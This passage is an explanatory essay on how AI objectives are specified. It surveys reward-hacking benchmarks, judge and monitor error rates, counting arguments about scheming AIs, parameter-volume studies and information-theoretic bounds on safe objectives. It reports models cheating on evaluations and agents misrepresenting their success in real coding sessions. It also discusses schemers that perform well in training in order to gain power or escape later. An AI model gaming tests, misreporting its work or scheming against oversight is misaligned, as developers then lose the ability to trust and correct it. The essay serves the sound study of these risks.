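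*Reward Hacking Benchmark* also shows that a failed search can prove little. Some models with exploit rates near zero on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions. The paper suggests that training suppresses exploits only while the model can still find an honest solution.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found no clear trend of more capable models finding more exploits in cybersecurity tests. Every model attempted to cheat at least some of the time, and AISI thinks the differences between models depend substantially on how developers trained them. A search for loopholes should therefore use several models, including ones that cheat often, rather than rely on the most capable one.

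Like the dilemmas that forced models to choose between values, tasks designed to tempt agents can't show how often problems arise in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2 per cent of 8,600 real coding sessions.

### Who decides what is unwanted?

A search needs a way to judge the loss from each policy it finds. Zhong and colleagues largely avoid this problem, because passing a contradictory test is a violation by design. They still had to check that the tests were contradictory. For SWE-bench tasks, they ran each altered test on the original correct solution and on the unrepaired program, and discarded it if either passed. This removed 8.8 per cent of the tests with one changed answer and 3.4 per cent of those with contradictory copies. They couldn't do the same for LiveCodeBench,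 which lacks standard solutions, so some of GPT-5's 2.9 per cent may be legitimate solutions to faulty tasks.

In most other tests, a person or a language model has to judge what the agent did. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1 per cent of successful runs on a set of cybersecurity tasks, whereas two earlier audits of similar tasks reported 3.4 and 0.3 per cent. The figures differ partly because the lowest, from the US standards agency NIST, is a share of all runs, while the other two are shares of successful runs. In Kouremetis's data, agents passed 41.5 per cent of runs but only 26.1 per cent without cheating, so successful cheating occurred in 15.4 per cent of all runs, which is still about 50 times NIST's figure. The audits also covered different models and used different detection methods, and NIST warns that its method may have missed some cases.

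Missed cases can make the measured rate much lower than the true rate. Zhong and colleagues used language models as monitors, which detected 86 to 89 per cent of the exploits on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 per cent on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. If a monitor catches half of all exploits and never raises a false alarm, a measured rate of 10 per cent means a true rate of 20 per cent. AISI treats the results from its own monitor as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

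False alarms raise the measured rate of exploits, and they matter most when exploits are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of runs contain an exploit, and a judge catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 2 per cent of the other runs. The measured rate will be about 2.9 per cent, and more than two thirds of the flagged runs will contain no exploit.

Searching makes the effect of the judge's errors worse, because it selects the policies that the judge rates as most harmful. The judge's score is only a proxy for the true loss, and the search can exploit errors in it. If a search examines 10,000 harmless policies and the judge is wrong about 1 per cent of them, it will report about 100 finds, all of them mistakes. Reviewing the finds by hand removes these mistakes, and one confirmed find is enough to prove a gap in the specification. But the review won't recover harmful policies that the judge rated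 as safe.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways of detecting exploits in programming tasks. A language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests helped little. Ambiguous cases are harder because the rules may not settle them. When AISI asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models called the behaviour wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

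Sometimes nobody has decided whether the behaviour is wanted, as in situation 8 at the records desk. A judge who calls either answer a failure is then making a decision that the desk's author should make.

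## Does the number of compliant policies predict which one training finds?

A search can prove that a harmful policy complies with a specification, but the policy does harm only if training produces it. One way to estimate how likely that is would be to count how many of the compliant policies are harmful. If most are, perhaps training will usually produce a harmful one. AI risk researchers disagree about whether this inference is sound, and experiments on neural networks have begun to test parts of it.

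### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a video game in which it earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it and kept going right.

"Collect the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in the training levels. So do countless stranger policies, such as going right in those levels and standing still in all others. The agent learned "go right". A count of these policies would suggest that it would learn an unintended one, but not that it would learn one of the simplest.

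Putting the coin in a random place in a couple of per cent of the training levels largely fixed the problem. Those levels ruled out always going right, but an astronomical number of other policies still fitted every training level and ignored the coin in other levels. Training therefore found the right policy even though nearly all the compliant ones were still wrong.

### The counting argument for scheming

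Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers a more dangerous kind of unintended policy. A *schemer* is an AI that performs well in training as a way of gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. Suppose an AI wants to prove as many theorems as possible, understands that it is being trained, and expects more computing power later if it does well now. It has a reason to give the answers its trainers want, and so would an AI with almost any other long-term goal. The counting argument builds on this:

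1. An AI that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward.
2. A schemer can earn a high reward with a very wide range of goals.
3. There are therefore more schemers than non-schemers that earn a high reward.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith prefers a looser version: because there are many ways to become a schemer, we should take the possibility seriously unless something about training prevents it. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a somewhat better-than-human AI that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and was trained by standard methods on long, varied tasks. He also describes pressures against scheming. A schemer has to do extra reasoning, which may lower its performance, and before the AI understands its situation, training penalises a schemer's goal whenever that goal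 reduces reward.

More varied training examples would be less effective against a schemer than they were against the agent that ran past the coin. Training could correct that agent because it failed the added levels, whereas a schemer would pass any new example it recognised as part of training.

### The same argument predicts that networks never generalise

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ordinary networks. Their example is a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function that fits the 992 problems can give any of those sums for each remaining problem, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit. Nearly all of them would get only about one in 20,000 of the remaining problems right, but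 the network learned to solve new problems.

Networks can be trained to generalise badly, so the reason isn't that they are incapable of it. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded image classifiers for doing badly on held-out images. The networks were nearly perfect on the training data but less than 53 per cent accurate on new images, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Ordinary training produced a network that was 98.5 per cent accurate.

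Belrose and Pope trace the error to the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when nothing is known to favour one. They reject the principle in general. They also reject Carlsmith's looser argument, because "lots of ways" to become a schemer is no better defined than "lots of ways" to memorise the data. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

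The addition example rules out giving all functions equal weight. It doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.1 per cent, because whatever leads training to functions that generalise might also lead it to schemers.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith answered with an analogy in which Bob ate at a restaurant on Saturday, in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, it seems reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that Bob recently played golf, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to the wrong guess about his leisure, but that tells us little about where he ate. Carlsmith argues that the failure of counting to predict how networks generalise likewise tells us little about their goals.

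The restaurant analogy makes counting look more predictive than it is. Restaurants need customers to stay open, so people in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants probably eat Chinese food often. The number of goals an AI could have does not similarly reflect which goals training has produced in the past.

Carlsmith accepts that direct evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh any count. As evidence of this kind, Belrose and Pope point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Carlsmith is not convinced that such evidence settles the matter. If training favours simplicity, for example, a schemer might have an advantage because its goal can be very simple, although Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning it has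 to do is probably a larger disadvantage.

### Hubinger's reply: count programs

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that the mistake was counting functions instead of the programs that compute them. If a computer reads its program from a string of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, a program that needs k particular bits has a probability of 2^−k.

Suppose a general method for addition takes 20 bits. A program that memorises the examples takes 40 bits, plus another 1,000 to determine its answers to all other problems. There are 2^1000 ways to fill in those extra bits, and each resulting program has a probability of 2^−1040, so together they have a probability of 2^−40. The general method has a probability of 2^−20, about a million times higher, so this way of counting correctly predicts that the computer will generalise.

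Hubinger then applies the same calculation to goals. Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits to specify. Having some long-term goal takes 25 bits, and specifying which one takes another 10, so there are 1,024 such goals of 35 bits each. Each is less likely than the intended goal, but their combined probability is 2^−25, which is 32 times the intended goal's. Under these assumptions, a weighting that predicts generalisation also predicts scheming.

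The result depends on the invented lengths. If having a long-term goal took 31 bits instead of 25, the intended goal would be twice as likely as all the others combined. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the calculation includes only one goal that earns a high reward without scheming. There may be many, such as goals that closely track the reward without any long-term plan. With 32 of these at 30 bits each, scheming and non-scheming goals would be equally likely overall. Hubinger agreed that more realistic assumptions complicate the calculation.

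One of the essay's authors replied that this weighting isn't indifferent, because it makes short programs exponentially more likely than long ones. The author also saw no reason why calculations about an idealised computer should apply to neural networks. Hubinger was willing to count settings of a real network's parameters instead, but thought nobody understood them well enough to do so effectively.

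### Random according to what?

*Bertrand's paradox* shows how much depends on the weighting. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three reasonable answers:

- Choose both ends at random. If one end is at a corner of the triangle, the chord is longer when the other end falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
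- Choose a random radius and a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer if the point is in the half of the radius nearer the centre, so the probability is 1/2.
- Choose a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer if the point lies within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

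Each method treats some set of possibilities as equally likely, and nothing in the word "random" tells us which set to use.

The probability that the records desk gives an outsider a confidential document without approval also depends on how the policies are weighted. It is 1/2 if the eight compliant policies have equal weight, and 0.8 under the earlier weighting for a builder who tends to release things. It may be close to zero under a strong preference for short programs, because the short program from the earlier comparison refuses this request.

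A 2026 forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, uses Bertrand's paradox to question predictions about what a superintelligent AI would want. Its author argues that we should study the process that selects an AI's goals instead of choosing a space of goals and measuring how much of it is friendly. A critic replied that the choice of space hardly matters, because friendly goals will be rare in almost any space unless someone builds in very specific information to favour them. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, since it assumes that training's selection process is typical.

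The author gave an example from biology. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly, because it selects for the ability to move around.

The two sides disagreed less than it first appeared. The author agreed that a count provides some evidence, but less the further it is from how developers train real systems. The critic illustrated this with made-up numbers for the chance that a superintelligent network would be friendly: one in 10^9999 for a random network, about 20 per cent after pretraining and perhaps 50 per cent after further training. On these numbers, the initial count barely affects the final estimate, which depends almost entirely on understanding what training does.

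### Counting a network's settings

A network's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and each possible setting of them is a point in *parameter space*. As with program texts, counting settings can give a very different answer from counting functions.

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. It answers yes if ax + by + c is greater than zero and no otherwise, where a, b and c can each be 1 or −1. The only training example requires the answer no when both inputs are 0. Of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two inputs, eight fit the example, and one of those always answers no. Of the network's eight settings of a, b and c, four fit the example (the ones where c is −1), and three of those always answer no. A random compliant function therefore has a 1/8 chance of always answering no, compared with 3/4 for a random compliant setting.

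Parameters in real networks usually vary continuously, so researchers measure the *volume* of the settings that produce a behaviour. Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis* in 2022. It holds that training tends to find solutions that occupy more of parameter space, and that networks generalise well because good solutions occupy much more of it than bad ones.

### How likely is a trained network to appear by chance?

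Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume around a trained network as follows:

1. Choose a random direction in parameter space.
2. Find how far the parameters can move in that direction before the network's outputs differ from the original ones by more than a small tolerance.
3. Repeat this in many directions, and convert the distances into a volume.
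4. Weight the volume by the distribution that developers use to choose a network's initial parameters. The result is the probability that a randomly initialised network would fall in this region and behave almost exactly like the trained one.

The conversion to volume is difficult because a network with n parameters has a volume proportional to the average of rⁿ, where r is the distance in each direction. With only 1,000 parameters, a direction in which r is 10 per cent larger contributes about 10⁴¹ times as much. A few rare directions therefore account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose use information that the training software already collects to sample directions with larger r more often, then correct for the uneven sampling.

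The estimates can still be far too low, but they are very unlikely to be far too high. The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of a million, for example, is at most one in a million. So when two versions of the method disagree, the larger estimate is almost certainly the better one.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000. Scherlis and Belrose compare this to guessing a particular atom in the observable universe correctly 4.5 million times in a row. Training could still have been likely to produce the model, because it does not work by drawing networks at random until one fits. The volume hypothesis concerns how the volumes of different solutions compare.

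To make that comparison, Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for mistakes on a separate set of images, much as Goldstein and colleagues had done. Both fitted the training data well. The poisoned network ended up with a smaller volume, which the method detected without using the poisoning images. But the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of its training, before it began to overfit. Comparing volumes is therefore informative only if the networks fit the data about equally well.

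The result supports the volume hypothesis but does not establish it. Scherlis and Belrose do not know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They also measure only the region around one network, and other regions might contain networks that behave the same way.

### Does training resemble random drawing?

A more direct test is to draw networks at random, keep those that fit the training data, and compare them with networks trained by *gradient descent*, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. If volume explains why networks generalise, both groups should do about equally well on new data.

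Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared random networks with trained ones, using 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. They collected 2,000 random networks that labelled all 16 correctly, and these averaged 82.8 per cent accuracy on new images. Gradient descent reached 96.3 per cent when it started from a standard choice of initial parameters. It averaged only 83.6 per cent when it started from those that Chiang and colleagues had used. The second result seems to support the volume hypothesis, but those initial parameters were so large that training almost stopped once it had fitted the images.

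Random drawing is practical only for very small tasks. Someone guessing between two labels would label 16 images correctly once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 images once in 4.3 billion. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) therefore used a method from physics to estimate what random drawing would produce with up to 600 images in ten categories. They simplified the problem by using networks whose parameters could only be 1 or −1.

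Their program changes a few parameters at a time and keeps a penalty for each combination of training and test accuracy. Each visit to a combination raises its penalty, which pushes the program towards rarer ones. Once the program visits every combination about equally often, the penalties show how common each one is. Some runs took nearly four weeks.

The table gives results for the simplest of three network designs. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training image, and "trained" is the average test accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent.

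| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: trained | Clothing: random | Clothing: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

A typical function that fits 600 images of digits is only 10 per cent accurate on new images, because it could label each one as any of the ten digits. A typical network that fits the same 600 is 75 per cent accurate. Most of the ability to generalise on this task therefore comes from the way parameters map to behaviour rather than from gradient descent.

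Gradient descent still did better in every comparison, though its advantage generally shrank as the training data grew. Pakman and colleagues tested two versions of it on three network designs and two sets of images. The advantage shrank in all 12 cases when the training data increased from 30 to 300 images, but from 300 to 600 it shrank in eight and grew in four. The trend is therefore less certain at the larger sizes and may not continue for the much larger datasets and networks used today.

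Other studies support the volume hypothesis more strongly. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, found that the most common solutions in a small network were very accurate on new data, and more so in deeper networks. According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that, in many models, the most common solutions generalised at least as well as those from highly tuned gradient descent. But in one of their examples, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

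### The intended solution can have a small volume

Even if training favours larger volumes, the largest may not belong to the solution we want. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different amounts of data and compared their volumes. A network trained on all 60,000 images in a standard set of handwritten digits also fits any 60 of them, so it satisfies the same small specification as a network trained on just those 60. The network trained on all the images was 97.7 per cent accurate on new digits, compared with 67.5 per cent for the one trained on 60. When they measured volume by how well a network fitted the 60 images, the more accurate network had a much smaller volume, and training on 60 images never found a network like it.

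As data was added, the less accurate network failed on new images and its volume shrank rapidly, until the more accurate solution had the larger volume. The extra levels in the coin game may have worked similarly, by removing a policy that was easy to find and leaving the intended policy as the easiest to find of those that remained.

Training didn't always favour larger volumes. In two tasks, one with points arranged in a spiral and one using arithmetic with remainders, training on enough data sometimes found solutions with smaller volumes than the available alternatives. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many small solutions, which together occupy more space than a few large ones, but their method measures one solution at a time, so it can't test this. In the arithmetic task, the volume also shrank steadily during a long training run, while accuracy on new problems first stayed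 flat and then rose sharply.

None of these experiments compared schemers with non-schemers. Scherlis and Belrose hope better volume estimates will eventually help detect scheming. They also suggest measuring the volume of the initial parameters that lead to a given behaviour after training, which would be almost exactly the probability that training produces it. Training with new random seeds already samples initial parameters, but finding a rare behaviour that way could take thousands of runs, and someone would still have to recognise it.

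## How much information would a safe objective need?

If training can't be trusted to favour good policies, the designer has to convey more about which policies are good. Information theory can measure how much more. According to an information-theoretic theorem published in March 2026, a sufficiently capable agent would need an impossibly long description of what people want.

### What a message tells us about a wish

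Suppose the author of the records desk's rules has settled on one of the eight compliant policies, and the builder thinks all eight are equally likely. The builder's uncertainty is then 3 bits. A note with the right answer for situation 7 leaves four policies, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so it gives the builder 1 bit of information about what the author wants. Ten pages restating the two rules give no information, because the builder already knows them. If notes about situation 7 are wrong one time in ten, a single note gives only 0.53 bits.

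*Mutual information* is the average amount by which a message reduces uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here X is what the sender wants and Y is the message. H(X) is the receiver's uncertainty (Shannon entropy) before the message, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty after it. A message of k binary digits can carry at most k bits, so a lower bound on the mutual information is also a lower bound on the length of a fixed-length message.

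### A capable agent with a proxy reward

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) apply this measure to a designer who gives an agent a proxy reward. An *outcome* is everything the agent will observe. The true reward, r\*, gives each outcome a value of at most 1. The designer conveys a proxy, r̂, by writing code, supplying training data or both. The agent knows how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest average proxy reward. I(r\*; r̂) is the number of bits of information the proxy provides about what the designer wants.

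Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two baselines. An *uninformed policy*, such as simple or random behaviour, uses no knowledge of the true reward or of the particular environment. It achieves little but does no great damage. An *uninformed reward* also carries no information about the true reward, but the agent maximising it knows the environment and can competently reshape the world to suit a goal nobody chose, which is how catastrophe arises in their model. They expect the average true reward in this case, V̄, to be close to zero.

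The *safety threshold*, V†, is the average true reward the agent must reach to count as safe. The *attainability* of an outcome is the agent's best chance of bringing it about, averaged over the environments it might be in. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and σ̄ the standard deviation of the true reward under an uninformed reward. If the agent reaches the threshold, then

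I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × d(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

where

d(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, d, gives the minimum number of bits needed to raise the average value of one outcome from b to a. If the threshold is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, this minimum is about 4 bits. The table shows what happens as individual outcomes become harder to attain.

| Attainability, p | Bits needed if V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001 | Bits needed if V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.000001 |
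|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 in a million | 4 million | 9 million |
| 1 in a billion | 4 billion | 9 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 4 trillion | 9 trillion |

The requirement only slightly more than doubles if uninformed optimisation becomes a thousand times worse, but it grows a thousandfold if outcomes become a thousand times harder to attain. A reward model with 3 billion parameters of 16 bits each can store at most 48 billion bits. Using the figures in the middle column, it could not store a safe reward once attainability fell below about one in 12 billion.

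### Why the requirement multiplies

The proof treats the proxy as a ranked list of outcomes:

1. Replace the proxy with the best estimate of the true reward that it allows. This adds no information, and the agent does at least as well.
2. Rank the outcomes by this estimate. The agent would like the first on the list, but averaged over environments, it ends up with any given outcome with probability at most p. At best, it gets each of the top 1/p outcomes with probability p.
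3. To reach the threshold, those outcomes must therefore have an average true reward of at least V†.
4. Without information, their average would be at most V̄ + σ̄/2. (The σ̄/2 is there because the proof counts negative rewards as zero, which raises the average.) Lifting one outcome to V† costs at least d bits.
5. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Information about one outcome therefore reveals nothing about the others, and the costs add up.

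Marklund and colleagues compare the list to a contingency plan. If each good outcome is attainable in only one environment in a million, the agent needs about a million good outcomes to fall back on.

Their main illustration is a coding agent, whose outcomes include every future prompt, data file and test log. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a plan would need millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula only requires the designer to pick out a good outcome, not to describe it in full. If one outcome in a million is good, that takes about 20 bits, however long the full description would be. The bound is therefore enormous only if attainability is extremely low or good outcomes are extremely rare.

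### Describing kinds of outcome

People rarely specify what they want one outcome at a time. For example, a rule against giving outsiders confidential documents without approval covers many possible futures. Marklund and colleagues allow for this in a second theorem, which assumes that outcomes fall into known groups, with the same true reward within each group and independent rewards across groups. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the attainability of the most attainable group.

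They argue that grouping similar outcomes would help little because those outcomes should be about equally attainable. In a deterministic environment where either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are, the group is exactly as hard to attain as any one of its members.

That is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million, independently of the rest. Then at least one of them is attainable in about 63 per cent of environments, so 1/p falls from a million to 1.6. With the figures in the table's middle column, the requirement drops from 4 million bits to about 6 bits.

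The groups of outcomes that people can describe may include bad ones. For example, a desk could keep every confidential document from outsiders by destroying the whole archive. Excluding such exceptions takes more information, and a capable optimiser is likely to find the ones the designer missed. How much information a safe objective needs therefore depends on how well ordinary concepts separate good outcomes from bad ones among those an optimiser would seek out. The theorem doesn't address this because it takes the groups as given.

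### What else the bound assumes

The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what the agent can attain. Human wishes probably violate this, since people mostly want things that people can sometimes get, such as food and company. It also assumes that the designer knows nothing about the particular environment beyond what the true reward reveals. A designer who knew which outcomes were attainable could leave the others out of the plan.

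Another premise is that an agent with an uninformed reward nearly always ends up somewhere bad. This depends on a choice of weighting, as the counting arguments about training do. If V̄ + σ̄/2 were 0.3 instead of 0.001, the information required at an attainability of one in a million would fall from 4 million bits to about 126,000. The bound disappears when V̄ + σ̄/2 reaches the threshold.

The theorem also requires that the objective be fixed in advance and score only outcomes. It therefore doesn't cover a rule that forbids an action whatever its results, or a system that takes feedback while it works. Marklund and colleagues suggest such feedback as a remedy, because the agent could ask about the outcomes it is considering. They say their results apply to any objective produced by today's industrial training methods, but they acknowledge that a deployed model whose parameters no longer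 change isn't explicitly maximising an objective. They leave open whether it might behave as if it were.

### A weaker optimiser can do better

The theorem concerns an agent that maximises its proxy without restraint. Marklund and colleagues prove that a limited agent can benefit from a proxy carrying as little information as we like. The agent starts with a random choice among the best uninformed policies and shifts towards those that the proxy favours, but pays a penalty for moving away from the starting mixture. The probability of each policy is then proportional to

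(starting probability) × exp(λ × average proxy reward)

where λ measures how hard the agent optimises. For the proof, they use a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward and a lot of random noise. At λ = 0, the agent does as well as an uninformed policy. As λ rises slightly above zero, its average true reward increases, provided that some of the starting policies really are better than others.

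An example shows why more optimisation can then be disastrous. Suppose half the starting policies have a true value and a proxy value of 1, and nearly all the others have a value of 0 on both. One policy in a million has a true value of −100 but a proxy value of 10.

| Optimisation strength, λ | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 1 | −0.45 |
| 2 | −99 |

Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways, by penalising a language model for moving far from its pretrained version or by stopping training early. The theorem guarantees only that some positive λ improves on the uninformed policy. The improvement may be small, and a designer who can't measure the true reward may not know when further optimisation starts to reduce it. Limiting the agent's optimisation also reduces how much good it can do.

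### Do models trained on human text already have the bits?

Human writing contains a great deal of information about what people want, and a language model absorbs some of it. The designer's own instructions could therefore be very short. The bound still applies, because I(r\*; r̂) counts all the information in the proxy, whether it comes from those instructions or from training data.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure how short such a contribution can be for ordinary tasks. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the model's weights. Nobody can compute this length exactly, so they build working programs and take the length of the shortest as an upper bound. Some of the programs contain a prompt compressed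 using the model, so text that the model predicts well takes up few bits.

A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score on school mathematics problems to 72.2 per cent. None of the three pretrained models tested scored above 29.6 per cent unaided. The program contained far too little information to teach mathematics, so it must have used what the model had already learned.

To remove more of the errors, Vergara-Browne and colleagues used a program of about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as long. It reached 78.4 per cent, and much larger programs brought no substantial improvement. A shorter program may exist, but such a steep rise in length would matter for a safe objective, because an optimiser could exploit even a few errors. Their tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the results don't show how many bits it would take to draw out a model's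 knowledge of human values.

Matthew Barnett, in *evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a forum post about earlier predictions of AI risk, argues that much of this knowledge is already accessible. GPT-4, a model far behind today's best, could tell people which outcomes were good or bad nearly as reliably as an ordinary person. A designer could therefore refer to a model's judgement instead of writing out a definition of good outcomes, and the reference would take very few bits. One reply was that subtle flaws in that judgement could compound into large differences in what a powerful system brings about. The reward models that agreed on familiar answers but not on optimised ones suggest that both claims can be true.

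Human values might also have a shorter description than a list of everything people want. In *the big picture of alignment talk part 1*, John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes values from the mechanisms that generate them. The values are complex, but the inborn mechanisms have to fit in the genome, and people learn the rest from their surroundings. In principle, an AI given those mechanisms and human-like experience could reconstruct human values about as closely as one person's values match another's. Commenters objected that Stone Age and modern people share most of their genes but not all their values. The AI would therefore also need the right cultural experience, and someone would have to choose the culture.

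### Can the bits be plentiful and still not help?

Wentworth describes the central challenge of alignment as getting enough bits of information about human values to narrow the search to acceptable solutions. A commenter replied that such bits are everywhere, since a camera pointed at almost anything in the modern world records some. The commenter thought the hard part is that nobody knows how to use them to make an advanced AI pursue any particular result.

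Wentworth answered that a bit is, by definition, the ability to halve a search space, so someone who can't use a message to narrow a search doesn't yet have information about its target. The commenter disagreed because information theory sets a limit on what a receiver could learn from a message but doesn't guarantee that the receiver can learn it. For example, two people with no common language need a translation to understand each other, even over an excellent telephone line.

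The commenter is right about the standard definition of mutual information, which depends only on how the message and the wish vary together. An encrypted copy of the desk's full policy may therefore carry all 3 bits to a builder who has the key, even though decoding it would take the builder centuries. Wentworth's point still matters in practice. In a later reply, he restated the difficulty as getting bits that are really about human values.

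The same disagreement arises over language models. According to Barnett's post, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, had always expected an advanced AI to understand human values, but worried that it would not care about them. Barnett accepts that a model's ability to judge outcomes doesn't solve this problem. The agent that ran past the coin is a small example of training that failed to instil the intended goal.

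Marklund and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent maximises exactly the proxy it receives. Their bound is therefore a necessary condition. A proxy with enough bits could still fail if training doesn't make the agent pursue it.

### Is it impossible to specify harm completely?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a stronger claim: no specification can completely capture harm, however long it is. If O is the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and S is the information in the specification, the proposed theorem is

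I(O; S) < H(O)

Defining harm outside the specification does not guarantee that it contains information the specification lacks, so this inference in the proof sketch fails. The difference between the two sides is H(O | S), the uncertainty about harm that remains after reading the specification, which can still be zero. For example, a coin toss happens outside a notebook, but a correct record in the notebook contains the full bit of information about the result. Similarly, a table of eight answers can convey everything the desk's author has decided.

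Young also argues that perfect alignment is impossible whenever a concept has more than one possible meaning, because its entropy is then positive. The coin is also a counterexample to this argument, since its entropy is 1 bit and the record captures all of it. The suggested measure of a specification's quality, I(O; S)/H(O), could help compare specifications, but a score below 1 would show only that a particular specification was incomplete.

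The conclusion could still be true for other reasons. Harm may depend on more circumstances than any document of practical length could cover, or people may disagree about what harm means. Young's example of medical triage, in which doctors can treat either five moderately injured patients or one severely injured patient, suggests the second reason. So does situation 8 at the records desk, because the author must choose an answer before a longer specification can include it.
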